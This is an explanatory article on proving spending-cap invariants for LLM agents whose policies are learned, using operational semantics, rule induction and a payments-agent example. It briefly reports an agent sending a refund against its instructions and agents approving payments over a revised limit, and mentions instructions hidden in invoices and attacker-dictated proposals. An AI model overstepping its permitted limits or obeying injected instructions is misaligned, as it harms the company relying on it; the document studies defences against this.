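# Proving bounded-behaviour guarantees for AI agents whose action rules are learned

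## What a bounded-behaviour guarantee says about an agent

A bounded-behaviour guarantee is a mathematical proof that a software agent can never leave a stated set of safe states, whatever happens while it runs. Computer scientists have proved such bounds for ordinary programs since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have wanted to prove them for agents built on large language models (LLMs), in which a trained model, rather than rules written by a programmer, determines each action.

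Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent that reads incoming invoices, decides which to pay and sends the money, and the company has capped its total payments at $100,000. Roughly similar agents exist. *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Smith, Bloomberg) describes a pilot in which agents start and complete business payments without human authentication. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, has an agent that assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* (2026), though a human or a separate system still has to release the money.

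A guarantee that the accounts agent cannot exceed its cap has to cover every possible run. These include runs in which a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the bank's server times out and the agent tries again, or somebody has hidden instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice. Nobody can list every run in advance, so the argument has to apply to all of them at once. That requires an exact account of the agent's states and how it moves between them.

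### The agent loop

An LLM agent works in a loop. In *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on deriving safety rules for agents, each turn begins when the agent observes the current state. The language model then produces an action, which names a tool and its arguments, and the environment returns an observation. Such an action is a tool call, a request to outside software to read or change something. The effect of each call on the environment's state matters for a bound. In *Soteria* (2026), a paper on verified planning for agents, each tool call takes the environment to a successor state, which is the same as the previous state if the tool is read-only.

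Suppose the accounts agent has already spent $62,000. It calls a tool that lists unpaid invoices without changing anything, and gets back an invoice for $30,000. The language model outputs a call to pay it. The payment software carries out the call, the total in the company's ledger rises to $92,000, and the agent receives a confirmation as text. The next turn starts from this new state.

A bound has to apply to the actual state, not the agent's belief about it, because what the agent has observed may not match what is true. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, includes an item in which a supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The first file one would open lists a limit of 100,000 per payment, but a later change notice, which took effect four days before the request, cut the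 limit to 50,000. An agent that stops at the first file approves a payment that the company no longer allows.

A bounded-behaviour guarantee also has to cover the whole state. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 or nothing, the other $60,000 or nothing, and each sees only its own part of the state. Both can follow their own rules and still exceed the budget by spending $105,000 in total.

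### Operational semantics

An operational semantics is a definition of how a system runs, in the form of inference rules for its steps. The standard way of writing one goes back to Plotkin, in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics* (1981). For a very simple version of the accounts agent, let $s$ be the total paid so far and $U$ the set of unpaid invoices. One rule is enough to describe payment:

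$$\frac{i \in U \qquad s + \mathrm{amount}(i) \le 100{,}000}{(s,\ U) \longrightarrow (s + \mathrm{amount}(i),\ U \setminus \{i\})}\ \text{Pay}$$

The conditions are above the line, and the step they allow is below it. In words, if $i$ is an unpaid invoice and the total so far plus the amount of $i$ is at most 100,000, then the system may go from its present state to one in which the total has grown by the amount of $i$ and $i$ is no longer unpaid. Such a step is called a transition, and a run is a chain of transitions from a starting state.

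When the total is $62,000, the rule allows the agent to pay the $30,000 invoice. When the total is $92,000, it doesn't allow the agent to pay a $15,000 invoice, because the second condition fails. If no other rule moves money, then no transition from that state pays that invoice. The rule doesn't specify which of several unpaid invoices goes first. Every order that satisfies the conditions is a possible run, so a claim about all runs has to hold for each of them.

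Pay is a small-step rule, which means it describes one step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives five small-step rules for an ordinary tool-calling agent. Infer sends the accumulated text to the language model and records the reply. Invoke turns that reply into a tool call, Execute runs the tool, and Feedback adds the tool's output to the accumulated text. Terminate ends the session when the reply contains no tool call. Only Execute changes the state of the tools, so the ledger stays the same during Infer, whatever the language model writes about payments.

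A big-step rule connects a starting point directly to a final result, without the intermediate states, as in "paying this batch from a total of $62,000 ends at $92,000". *Virtual Machinations* (Meijer, 2024) describes a tool-calling agent with two such rules. If the language model answers without calling a tool, that answer completes the result. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding software replaces any return value the model made up with the one the tool actually returned, then continues with the same two rules until there is an answer.

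Big-step rules are compact, but a guarantee stated with them can miss a broken cap. A derivation is the finite tree of rule applications that shows a result is licensed, and Meijer points out that a run that crashes or never ends has no derivation. Suppose an agent with a $100,000 cap pays $60,000 twice and then crashes. The run has no final result, so the claim "every final result respects the cap" remains true even though the company is $20,000 over. Small-step rules avoid this problem because they include the state after the second payment, which can be checked against the cap.

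### Written and learned policies

An agent's policy is the part that chooses its next action from what it has seen. (Many papers also use "policy" for a written list of permissions, but "rule set" is clearer for that.) A programmer could write the accounts agent's policy in a few lines of code. The agent would pay an invoice that matches a purchase order and fits under the cap, send a matching invoice that does not fit to a manager, and reject all others. Someone proving a property of this policy can check the three branches one at a time, and only the first moves money.

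Vendors now advertise agents without such branches. In a press release, Tipalti, which sells payment software, contrasts its accounts-payable agent with automation that relies on "predefined rules". It says the agent draws on vendor history and accounting data, and improves through users' feedback. The press release is not evidence of how well the agent works, but it describes the change accurately enough.

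Like the code, a learned policy takes in observations and outputs an action. But training has fixed it as numbers, called weights, and an LLM has "billions (or even trillions)" of them, according to Meijer. Someone who has the weights can print them all but will not find a branch for "the amount exceeds the cap", because nobody wrote one and training did not have to produce one in a recognisable place. Software also usually picks the model's words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Meijer therefore treats the language model as a relation between inputs and possible outputs. In their rules, Kamath and colleagues assume only that it is a function from non-empty strings to non-empty strings.

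Writing the cap into the agent's instructions does not restore the missing branch, because instructions are part of the input to the learned function, and the weights determine how the function responds to them. Kamath and colleagues tested a customer-service agent whose instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a scripted customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal. Across all the retail and airline tasks, with nothing enforcing the rules, that model followed them 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. These models date from 2025 and later ones may well score higher, but a higher score would still be a frequency, not a guarantee that the agent always follows the rules.

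The difference extends to steps as small as copying a number. A payment program copies the amount from the invoice, while a learned policy writes it out again and may "correct" it. Meijer gives the example of a weather tool that returns 10,000°F and a language model that silently passes on 100°F.

### Safety and liveness

The spending cap is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows after finitely many steps. If the agent overspends, an auditor can identify the payment that broke the cap. "Every valid invoice eventually gets paid or goes to a manager" is a liveness property, meaning that it requires something to happen eventually. No finite record can refute it, because the agent might still deal with the invoice later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the agent must deal with every invoice by its due date, an auditor can detect a violation once that date has passed.

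An agent that does nothing satisfies every cap and prohibition. Hillel Wayne goes slightly too far in his newsletter, Computer Things, when he remarks that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties, since doing nothing breaks a deadline. A proof of the cap is therefore consistent with an agent that never pays anybody. It also allows for an agent that pays $99,000 to a fraudster, because the cap restricts only the total, not the recipients.

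Bounded-behaviour guarantees are guarantees of safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, need a different kind of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a property true in every state that a run can reach, while a liveness proof typically uses a quantity that must keep shrinking until the good thing happens. Sterling proves only safety and leaves liveness to a separate paper, as is common.

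### Tests, probabilities and proofs

People who say that an agent "stays under its cap" may mean any of these:

1. In testing, nobody saw it exceed the cap.
2. The probability that it exceeds the cap is small.
3. No run that the rules license exceeds the cap.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) is unusually careful about the difference when addressing a related problem, agents that run up bills for LLM calls. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from public software projects and wrote a library that refuses any call whose estimated cost would take a session over its cap. There was no overspend in 382 live sessions. Khan gives most weight to another 160 independent runs, at several settings of the model's randomness, which also had no violations.

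Taken only as test results, those 160 runs would exclude violation rates above about 1.9% at the usual 95% confidence. An agent that overspent in 18 of every 1,000 sessions would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. At 1,000 sessions a day, the deployment size Khan uses to work out costs, that agent would overspend in about 18 sessions a day.

A claim about probability can be much stronger than this, but it assumes a distribution of situations that the agent will meet. An invoice that a supplier writes to deceive the agent is not a random draw from last year's invoices. Small risks also add up over many payments. If each of 2,395 payments, the number in Coupa's first five weeks, had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of a violation, the chance of at least one would be about 21%.

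The third claim does not refer to any probability distribution. Sterling's main theorem, for instance, is that the system preserves its invariants whatever its agents propose, whether a proposal comes from a model's invention, a tool error or an attacker. The theorem applies equally to every run. In a results table, such a guarantee can be hard to tell from a good test score. Kamath and colleagues report 100% conformance with their enforcement switched on, which is a measurement on benchmark tasks. They also claim a guarantee, which depends on whether their argument about the rules is correct and not on the benchmark results.

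Real systems mix these kinds of support. In Khan's library, the compiler rejects any program that would spend the same budget twice, so no budget is spent twice if the compiler is sound. The spending cap follows by simple arithmetic if the cost estimate is never too low, but only measurements support that condition. The argument also assumes that limiting the output's length limits the bill. This is false for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden text that the limit does not cover.

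### Proofs are about a model

Such proofs always rest on assumptions of this sort. A proof is about the rules, which form a mathematical model of the agent and its tools, and it applies to the real agent only as far as the rules describe that agent. *ToolGate* (2026) states this condition explicitly. It gives each tool a contract specifying what must hold before a call and what will hold after it. It then sketches a proof that every reachable run is safe if all the contracts are sound and the starting state satisfies the invariant. Someone has to check separately that a real payment tool keeps its contract.

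A proof about all runs can use a very crude model of the agent, as long as the model's rules allow everything the real agent might do. For example, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) represents the language model's internal state as a step counter, and its rules let the agent make either the next move of its plan or a call that an attacker has injected.

A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. Somebody could prove that the assistant in *DEPUTYBENCH* never approves a payment above 100,000, the limit in the older file, and the proof would still hold if the assistant approved the forbidden payment of 86,400. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls a successful check against a wrong specification "false assurance". Sterling puts badly stated invariants outside the scope of the theorems. Because real software has bugs, Sterling also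 advises builders to add a separate layer that watches for the behaviour the theorems rule out.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Most methods that check a plan before it runs need a workflow fixed in advance, and checks made during the run cover only single steps or short stretches. A spending cap is a more modest guarantee, but the learned policy complicates even that. In the five rules of Kamath and colleagues, money moves only at Execute, but the amount Execute receives comes from Infer, where the language model is. If Execute pays whatever amount it receives, a proof of the cap depends on facts about a function whose cases nobody can inspect. If written code between the two rejects every amount that would exceed the cap, the proof may not need any facts about that function. It therefore matters,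 for any such proof, which steps depend on knowing how the agent chooses its actions.

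## Proving an invariant by induction over written rules

The accounts agent can have endlessly many runs, but its operational semantics has only a few rules. A proof by induction covers every run by showing that the starting state has some property and that no rule leads from a state with the property to a state without it. For the agent whose only rule was Pay, the total stays within the $100,000 spending cap because it starts at zero and Pay applies only when the new total would be at most $100,000.

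Most systems take more work, often because one step checks the cap and another moves the money. Starting with a written policy helps because anyone can read its code to see which actions it may choose.

### Structural induction

Structural induction proves a property of every expression, program or plan by working up from its smallest parts. Plotkin uses it for a small programming language whose arithmetic expressions are numbers, variables, and sums, differences and products of other expressions. Leaving out differences and products for the moment, the principle for a property $A$ of expressions is

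$$\big[\forall m.\ A(m)\big]\ \wedge\ \big[\forall x.\ A(x)\big]\ \wedge\ \big[\forall e,e'.\ A(e)\wedge A(e')\Rightarrow A(e+e')\big]\ \Longrightarrow\ \forall e.\ A(e)$$

where $m$ stands for any number, $x$ for any variable, and $e$ and $e'$ for any expressions. In words, if every number and every variable has the property, and adding two expressions that have it always gives another that has it, then every expression has it. Differences and products each add a clause like the one for sums.

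If no number or variable in the language can be negative, one might try to prove by induction that every expression has a value of at least zero. Sums and products preserve this property, but the proof fails at the clause for differences because 3 − 5 is negative.

The chapter *Some principles of induction* in Winskel's textbook *The Formal Semantics of Programming Languages* (1993) also describes argument by cases, a simpler form of induction for properties that depend only on the outermost form of an expression. The accounts agent's written policy is short enough for this method, which needs one case for each of the policy's three branches.

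Plotkin also proves that if a program in the small language never assigns to a variable, running the program cannot change that variable. A program that keeps the company's total in one variable and never assigns to it therefore cannot change the total. This result is closer to a bound on behaviour.

Structural induction handles every case in this proof except loops. For example, if neither of two commands changes the variable, then running one after the other does not change it either. To run `while b do c`, the machine tests `b` and, if it is true, runs `c` and then the whole loop again. Structural induction only lets us assume the result for smaller parts of a program, so it does not cover this repeated run of the loop. Plotkin handles this case by ordinary induction on the number of steps in the run.

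### Rule induction

Winskel proves the same fact by rule induction, which follows the rules used to derive a result instead of the text of the program. Write an instance of a rule as $X/y$, where $X$ is the finite set of its premises and $y$ is its conclusion. Let $R$ be the set of all rule instances and $I_R$ the set of everything they can derive. Then for any property $A$,

$$\forall x\in I_R.\ A(x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{for every } X/y \text{ in } R \text{ with } X\subseteq I_R,\ \ \big(\forall x\in X.\ A(x)\big)\Rightarrow A(y)$$

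We can prove that everything derivable has the property by showing that each rule's conclusion has it whenever all its premises do. Axioms are rules with no premises, so we must prove directly that their conclusions have the property.

Rule induction also handles loops. When a loop repeats, its rule has one premise about the test, one about a single pass through `c`, and one about the rest of the loop. The last premise is about the same program text as the conclusion, but rule induction only requires its derivation to be smaller, which it is. If the variable keeps its value during the pass and the rest of the loop, it keeps its value throughout.

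Induction over rules is valid because derivations are finite. Winskel defines a set as closed under the rules if, whenever it contains all the premises of a rule instance, it also contains the conclusion. A closed set contains the conclusions of all the axioms, since axioms have no premises. It then contains whatever follows from those by one more rule, and so on to the last line of any derivation, so it contains everything derivable. Therefore, if the things with property $A$ form a closed set, everything derivable has property $A$.

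Winskel introduced the name "rule induction" in lecture notes of 1984 for a principle that was already well known. (In machine learning, the same name means learning rules from data.) Structural induction is the special case in which the rules are those of a grammar, such as "if $e$ and $e'$ are expressions, then $e+e'$ is an expression". Proofs of type soundness, which show that well-typed programs avoid certain errors, use the same techniques.

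### Induction over the length of a run

For an agent, the most useful kind of induction counts steps. Let $B(n)$ be the claim that every state an agent can be in after exactly $n$ steps has property $A$. Then

$$B(0)\ \wedge\ \forall n.\ \big(B(n)\Rightarrow B(n+1)\big)\ \Longrightarrow\ \forall n.\ B(n)$$

This is the induction that schools teach for whole numbers, but it is also rule induction in another form. Let $\sigma_0$ be the starting state and $\mathrm{Reach}$ the set of states that some run can reach. Two rules define that set:

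$$\frac{}{\sigma_0\in\mathrm{Reach}}\qquad\qquad\frac{\sigma\in\mathrm{Reach}}{\sigma'\in\mathrm{Reach}}\ \ \text{if }\ \sigma\longrightarrow\sigma'$$

The starting state is reachable, and so is any state one transition away from a reachable state. The transition is a side condition of the second rule, not a premise, because it is not a claim about membership of $\mathrm{Reach}$. *Structural Operational Semantics*, a textbook chapter that defines runs of zero or more steps by similar rules, notes that the distinction between premises and side conditions matters when stating the induction principle. Here the principle is that if $\sigma_0$ has property $A$, and every transition from a reachable state with $A$ leads to a state with $A$, then every reachable state has $A$.

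A derivation showing that a state is reachable is a single column, with one line for each state on the way there. A longer derivation corresponds to a longer run, so induction over these derivations is equivalent to induction over the number of steps. Winskel's general construction of a derivable set starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds whatever follows from the current set by one application of a rule. For $\mathrm{Reach}$, the first round adds the starting state, the second adds the states one step away, and so on.

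*Some principles of induction* explains why all these methods work. An expression, a derivation or a whole number can't be broken into smaller ones forever. So if a property failed anywhere, it would fail at some smallest case, but the induction step rules out a smallest failure.

### Invariants from Turing to Hoare

Programmers reasoned this way long before Plotkin wrote down transition rules. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names three articles that started the subject: Turing's *Checking a large routine* (1949), Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Turing, quoted in the lecture slides *Software Specification*, proposed that the programmer make definite assertions that someone else could check one by one, and from which the correctness of the whole program would easily follow.

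Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a method. Each connection in the flow of control gets a proposition that must be true whenever the program passes along it. To prevent arbitrary choices of propositions, Floyd requires that for each command, if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out must be true as well. Checking each command once then covers every path through the program, by induction on the number of commands executed.

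Hoare's notation is $\{A\}\ c\ \{B\}$, which means that if $A$ is true before command $c$ runs, and $c$ finishes, then $B$ is true afterwards. $A$ is the precondition and $B$ the postcondition, and together they form a contract for $c$. The rule for loops is

$$\frac{\{A\wedge b\}\ c\ \{A\}}{\{A\}\ \mathbf{while}\ b\ \mathbf{do}\ c\ \{A\wedge\neg b\}}$$

An invariant of a loop is a condition $A$ that each pass preserves. If $A$ is true before the loop starts, it is still true when the loop ends. An agent is also a loop, with one or two tool calls on each pass.

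The conclusion of Hoare's rule concerns only the state in which the loop ends, so, like a big-step rule, it can miss a breach of the spending cap during the loop. A proof of the cap has to show that every transition preserves the invariant.

### A payments agent with a written policy

Suppose the accounts agent now approves invoices first and pays them later. Its state is a pair $(s, P)$, where $s$ is the money paid so far and $P$ is the collection of amounts it has approved but not yet paid. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, so the cap is 100. The agent starts at $(0,\varnothing)$, with nothing paid and nothing approved. Two rules describe everything it can do:

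$$\frac{\text{the policy proposes } v\qquad s+\mathrm{sum}(P)+v\le 100}{(s,\ P)\longrightarrow(s,\ P\cup\{v\})}\ \text{APPROVE}$$

$$\frac{v\in P}{(s,\ P)\longrightarrow(s+v,\ P\setminus\{v\})}\ \text{PAY}$$

APPROVE adds an amount $v$ to the approved collection $P$ if the money already paid, the money already approved and $v$ add up to at most 100. PAY moves an amount from $P$ to the total paid. $P$ can contain the same amount twice, and PAY then removes only one copy. The written policy proposes only invoice amounts, which are always positive.

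In one possible run, the agent approves 60, approves 30 and then pays the 60, which brings it to $(60,\{30\})$. It can now approve an invoice for 10 but not one for 15, because 60 + 30 + 15 is 105.

The property to prove is $s\le 100$. It is true in every reachable state, but a direct induction fails at PAY. The starting state has the property, and APPROVE does not change $s$. However, the state $(90,\{30\})$ satisfies $s\le 100$, and PAY leads from there to $(120,\varnothing)$, which does not.

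No run reaches $(90,\{30\})$, but the induction step assumes only that $s\le 100$, which does not exclude this state. So $s\le 100$ is an invariant but not an inductive invariant. Every transition must preserve an inductive invariant from any state that satisfies it, reachable or not.

Winskel's formula requires a check only where the premises are derivable, which here means only from reachable states. This does little to help, because to leave out $(90,\{30\})$ one would first have to prove that no run reaches it, and the original question is which states runs can reach.

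The usual remedy is to strengthen the property until the rules do preserve it. Let $J(s,P)$ be the claim that

$$s+\mathrm{sum}(P)\le 100\quad\text{and every amount in } P \text{ is positive.}$$

The proof then goes through as follows.

1. Start. In $(0,\varnothing)$ the sum is 0, which is at most 100, and $P$ contains no amounts, so none of them fails to be positive.
2. APPROVE, the sum. Afterwards the money paid and approved comes to $s+\mathrm{sum}(P)+v$, and the rule applies only if this is at most 100.
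3. APPROVE, the amounts. Those already in $P$ are positive by assumption. The new amount $v$ is positive because the written policy proposes only invoice amounts. ★
4. PAY, the sum. Afterwards it is $(s+v)+(\mathrm{sum}(P)-v)$, which equals $s+\mathrm{sum}(P)$, so it is still at most 100.
5. PAY, the amounts. Everything left in $P$ was there before, so it is positive.
6. The cap. By induction, $J$ is true in every reachable state. Since the amounts in $P$ are positive, $\mathrm{sum}(P)$ is at least 0, and therefore $s\le s+\mathrm{sum}(P)\le 100$.

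Only the starred line uses a fact about how the agent chooses its actions. The other lines depend on the two rules, and hold whichever invoice the agent approves first and however long it waits to pay.

Lines 2 and 4 keep $s+\mathrm{sum}(P)$ at or below 100 whatever the policy proposes, but this limits $s$ to 100 only if the unpaid amounts cannot be negative. In the state $(150,\{-50\})$, the sum is exactly 100, but the company has paid out 50 more than it allowed. Line 6 excludes this state because the amounts are positive, which depends on the starred line.

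The proof also settles the status of $(90,\{30\})$. Its sum is 120, so no run reaches it.

### Finding the stronger invariant

Finding $J$ is hard, but checking it takes only a few minutes. *Some principles of induction* describes this difficulty for induction in general, where a stronger property gives the prover more to assume in the induction step but also more to prove, and the extra part may be unnecessarily difficult or even impossible to prove.

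For the payments agent, the induction hypothesis $s\le 100$ is too weak, and the proof fails at PAY. The hypothesis "$s+\mathrm{sum}(P)\le 90$, and every amount is positive" is too strong. It would imply the cap, but the proof fails at APPROVE, which can raise the sum to 100. Plotkin advises choosing the induction hypothesis as strong as possible, which is good advice provided the rules preserve that hypothesis.

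Limiting $s$ plus any fixed number of approved amounts does not give a suitable $J$, because PAY can break the limit when $P$ holds one more amount. PAY broke $s\le 100$ by adding an approved amount to $s$, so one candidate for $J$ requires $s+v\le 100$ for every amount $v$ in $P$. This excludes $(90,\{30\})$ but allows $(60,\{30,40\})$, where each amount fits under the cap separately. Paying the 30 then gives $(90,\{40\})$, which breaks the requirement. Requiring $s$ plus any two amounts to be at most 100 fails in the same way for some states with three amounts.

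Each repair is correct but leaves a slightly larger counterexample. To end the sequence, one has to notice the pattern and use the sum of everything in $P$. This takes only a little insight here because the system is tiny. In a real payments system, the state might also include currencies, refunds, pending transfers and several approvers, and the invariant would have to relate all of them.

If the cap holds, a suitable invariant always exists. "This state is reachable" is one, since it is true at the start, every transition preserves it, and by assumption it implies the cap. But it doesn't help by itself, because checking whether a state satisfies it means solving the original problem. A useful invariant must also be easy to check. No algorithm can find one in every case, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever reaches a bad state.

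Tools are much better at the checking. Given a program and an invariant, a verification-condition generator produces the logical formulas that must be true, and an automated solver tries to prove them. The payments agent would need one formula for the start, one for each of the two rules, and one for the claim that $J$ implies the cap. If a formula is false, the solver can often produce a state that shows why. Someone who tried $s\le 100$ as the invariant might get back $(90,\{30\})$, which hints at what is missing.

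Other tools search for the invariant itself, typically among formulas of a fixed shape, and their success depends heavily on that shape. Suppose a tool records only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Both $s$ and $\mathrm{sum}(P)$ can reach 100, though never at the same time, so the tool can at best record that each is between 0 and 100. That description includes $(90,\{30\})$, so the proof fails at PAY again. A tool that can also record limits on the sum of two quantities has a much better chance.

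### Why the list of rules has to be closed

The proof has a case for the starting state and a case for each rule. It covers all runs only because nothing except the rules can change the state. Plotkin ensures this by defining a system's transitions as exactly those that its rules establish.

Suppose the company later wants some invoices paid at once, and a programmer adds a third rule:

$$\frac{\text{the policy proposes } v\qquad s+v\le 100}{(s,\ P)\longrightarrow(s+v,\ P)}\ \text{URGENT}$$

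URGENT checks the cap before it spends anything, and it preserves $s\le 100$ from every state, which PAY does not. But the check does not count money that the agent has already promised, so a later PAY can exceed the cap. From $(60,\{30\})$ the agent can make an urgent payment of 40, which gives $(100,\{30\})$. PAY then takes the total to 130.

The old proof was correct, but it covered only APPROVE and PAY. Adding URGENT requires checking a new case, and URGENT does not preserve $J$. We can fix this by making URGENT count approved money too, requiring $s+\mathrm{sum}(P)+v\le 100$. URGENT then preserves $J$, because it leaves $P$ unchanged and so everything in $P$ stays positive.

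If the company deletes a rule or adds a condition to one, any invariant that all the old transitions preserved still holds, because the change only removes transitions.

The list of rules also has to include changes that the agent does not make. If the bank deducts fees from the same budget, or an employee can pay bills from it by hand, then $s$ can rise without APPROVE or PAY. Unless someone writes rules for these events and checks them, the proof applies only to a company where they never happen. If the agent can acquire new tools after the proof, the list may also grow.

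### Runs that never end

The payments agent as it stands cannot run forever. If amounts are in whole cents, each approval uses at least one cent of the $100,000, so there can be at most ten million approvals and ten million payments. But real agents often keep running when there is nothing to pay. Suppose another rule lets the agent check its inbox without changing $s$ or $P$. The agent can then check its inbox indefinitely, and the proof needs one more case, which is trivial because the state stays the same.

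Induction over finite runs also covers endless runs, because every state in an endless run is reached after a finite number of steps. If an endless run broke the cap, it would break it at some particular payment, say at step 4,000. The first 4,000 steps would then be a finite run that breaks the cap, which the induction has already ruled out.

This argument works because the cap is a safety property. It would not show that the agent eventually pays everything it approves, since an agent might approve an invoice for 30 and then check its inbox forever. To prove that liveness property, one would have to assume that the agent does not put off PAY forever. The proof could then use the number of approved invoices still waiting as its decreasing quantity.

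The argument also depends on using small-step rules, because an endless run has no big-step derivation. Winskel proves this for `while true do skip`, which loops forever. If the big-step rules gave this program a final state, there would be a smallest derivation of one. Its last rule would be the rule for a loop whose condition is true, which has a derivation for the rest of the loop as a premise. The rest of the loop is the same program, so that derivation would be smaller than the smallest, a contradiction. With small-step rules, each state the run reaches has a finite derivation in $\mathrm{Reach}$, however long the run continues.

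## Replacing the written policy with a learned one

Suppose the company replaces the code that chose the agent's payments with a language model and leaves APPROVE and PAY unchanged. The starred line of the proof relied on the written policy proposing only positive amounts. Nobody can establish that about a language model by inspecting its weights, so the line is no longer justified.

The cap can now fail. Starting from $(0,\varnothing)$, with amounts in thousands of dollars as before:

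1. The policy proposes −50. The total paid and approved would be −50, which is at most 100, so APPROVE gives $(0,\{-50\})$.
2. The policy proposes 150. The total would be −50 + 150 = 100, so APPROVE gives $(0,\{-50,150\})$.
3. PAY takes the 150 first, which gives $(150,\{-50\})$.

That state breaks the cap, although every step obeyed the rules. A negative proposal is plausible because suppliers issue credit notes with negative totals, and a model could mistake one for an invoice. A tester could easily miss the problem, because if PAY takes the −50 first, $s$ goes to −50 and then to 100, and never exceeds the cap.

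### Moving the fact from the policy to the rule

One repair would be to prove that this particular model never proposes a negative amount, which means proving something about its weights. It is much cheaper to make APPROVE check the sign:

$$\frac{v\ge 0\qquad s+\mathrm{sum}(P)+v\le 100}{(s,\ P)\longrightarrow(s,\ P\cup\{v\})}\ \text{APPROVE}$$

The conditions above the line are the rule's guard, which written software checks before the step happens. The rule no longer includes the condition "the policy proposes $v$", so $v$ can be any number.

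The invariant $J$ needs one change, from "every amount in $P$ is positive" to "every amount in $P$ is at least zero". The starred line now holds because APPROVE applies only when $v\ge 0$. The last line still holds because it uses only $\mathrm{sum}(P)\ge 0$. The proof no longer depends on the policy.

Each approval used to take up at least one cent of the budget, but the agent can now approve amounts of 0 forever. The cap still holds because the induction also covers endless runs.

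A language model produces text, so ordinary software has to turn "150" into a number before the guard can check it. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the result can be NaN ("not a number"), and comparing NaN with anything using ≤ or > gives false. Code that approves an amount only if the new total is at most 100 therefore refuses NaN, while code that refuses an amount only if the new total is over 100 approves it. The rule above corresponds to the first version.

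### A proof for every policy

The same repair works for any agent whose actions all pass through written rules. Write $\sigma\xrightarrow{\,a\,}\sigma'$ if the rules let the system go from state $\sigma$ to state $\sigma'$ when the policy proposes $a$. (Choosing which approved amount to pay next counts as a proposal.) Let $I$ be a property of states. The theorem is that if

$$I(\sigma_0)\quad\text{and}\quad \forall \sigma,a,\sigma'.\ \big(I(\sigma)\wedge \sigma\xrightarrow{\,a\,}\sigma'\big)\Rightarrow I(\sigma')$$

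then for every policy, every state that the system can reach under that policy has property $I$.

To prove it, take any policy $\pi$. Given the history $h_n$ of the first $n$ steps, $\pi$ allows some set $\pi(h_n)$ of next proposals. A run under $\pi$ is a sequence

$$\sigma_0\xrightarrow{a_0}\sigma_1\xrightarrow{a_1}\sigma_2\longrightarrow\cdots\qquad\text{with } a_n\in\pi(h_n)\text{ for each } n.$$

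The starting state has property $I$. If $\sigma_n$ has it, then so does $\sigma_{n+1}$, because the second condition covers every proposal and $a_n$ is one of them. By induction, every state in the run has property $I$.

The proof never uses the fact that $a_n\in\pi(h_n)$, so it holds for any policy $\pi$. The policy can have a long memory or choose at random. Somebody could retrain it halfway through the run, or an attacker could dictate its proposals. Sterling proved a theorem of this kind, that a system preserves its invariants whatever its agents propose.

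The theorem requires that the policy can change the state only through the rules, so it doesn't cover a model that can also log in to the bank's website. The software must also carry out each check and the change that follows it as one step. Otherwise, if two copies of the payments agent each propose 60 at the same moment, the software could check both proposals against a total of 0 before recording either, and approve 120 in all.

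Conversely, if a bound holds for every policy, some proof of this kind exists. Its invariant can be "some sequence of proposals leads to this state". For any sequence of proposals, there is a policy that would produce it, so this invariant implies the bound. Like "this state is reachable", it is no easier to check than the bound itself.

A particular policy may be safe without satisfying the theorem's conditions. The old APPROVE preserved the cap under the written policy, but not under every policy. Adding a guard to make the proof hold for every policy can therefore block useful actions. The guard $v\ge 0$ prevents the agent from recording a genuine credit note, so somebody has to handle it separately.

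### The spy in Paulson's protocol proofs

Security researchers were proving guarantees that hold against arbitrary opponents long before language models existed. A cryptographic protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two parties on an insecure network agree on a secret key or confirm each other's identity. A proof that it works must hold even though nobody can predict the attacker's choices.

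Paulson (1998), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, represents a run as a trace, a list of events such as "A sends X to B". Each step of the protocol becomes a rule for adding an event to a trace. One more rule describes a spy who sees all the traffic:

$$\frac{\tau\text{ is a trace}\qquad X\in\mathrm{synth}(\mathrm{analz}(H))\qquad B\ne\mathrm{Spy}}{\tau\text{ followed by "Spy sends } X \text{ to } B\text{" is a trace}}$$

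Here $H$ contains every message in the trace so far and everything the spy knew at the start. The set $\mathrm{analz}(H)$ contains whatever the spy can extract from $H$ by splitting messages into parts and decrypting them with keys he holds. The operator $\mathrm{synth}$ then adds every message he can build from those parts. The rule lets the spy send anyone else any message he can build, at any time, and includes no strategy for choosing among them.

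A simple theorem is that the spy never obtains an honest party's long-term private key. The proof is by induction over the rules. The honest parties' rules never have them send such a key, so those cases are easy. In the spy's case, he builds the new message from what he already has, which by the induction hypothesis includes no such key. This argument works whichever message he chose. The spy's rule is the same in every protocol, and Paulson could often leave his case to an automatic procedure in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The Isabelle tutorial describes the general strategy as formalising the system's operational semantics and then using rule induction.

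The honest parties are also free to answer old messages, answer several times or never answer. Paulson argues that a protocol that is safe under these conditions stays safe when designers add time-outs and further checks. Adding a condition to a payment rule can't break an invariant for the same reason.

The spy cannot send every possible message, because in the formal model he can't break encryption or guess keys or large random numbers. Only the guard limits what a language model can send, and somebody has to put that guard between the language model and the bank.

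### How much the ToolGate theorem assumes

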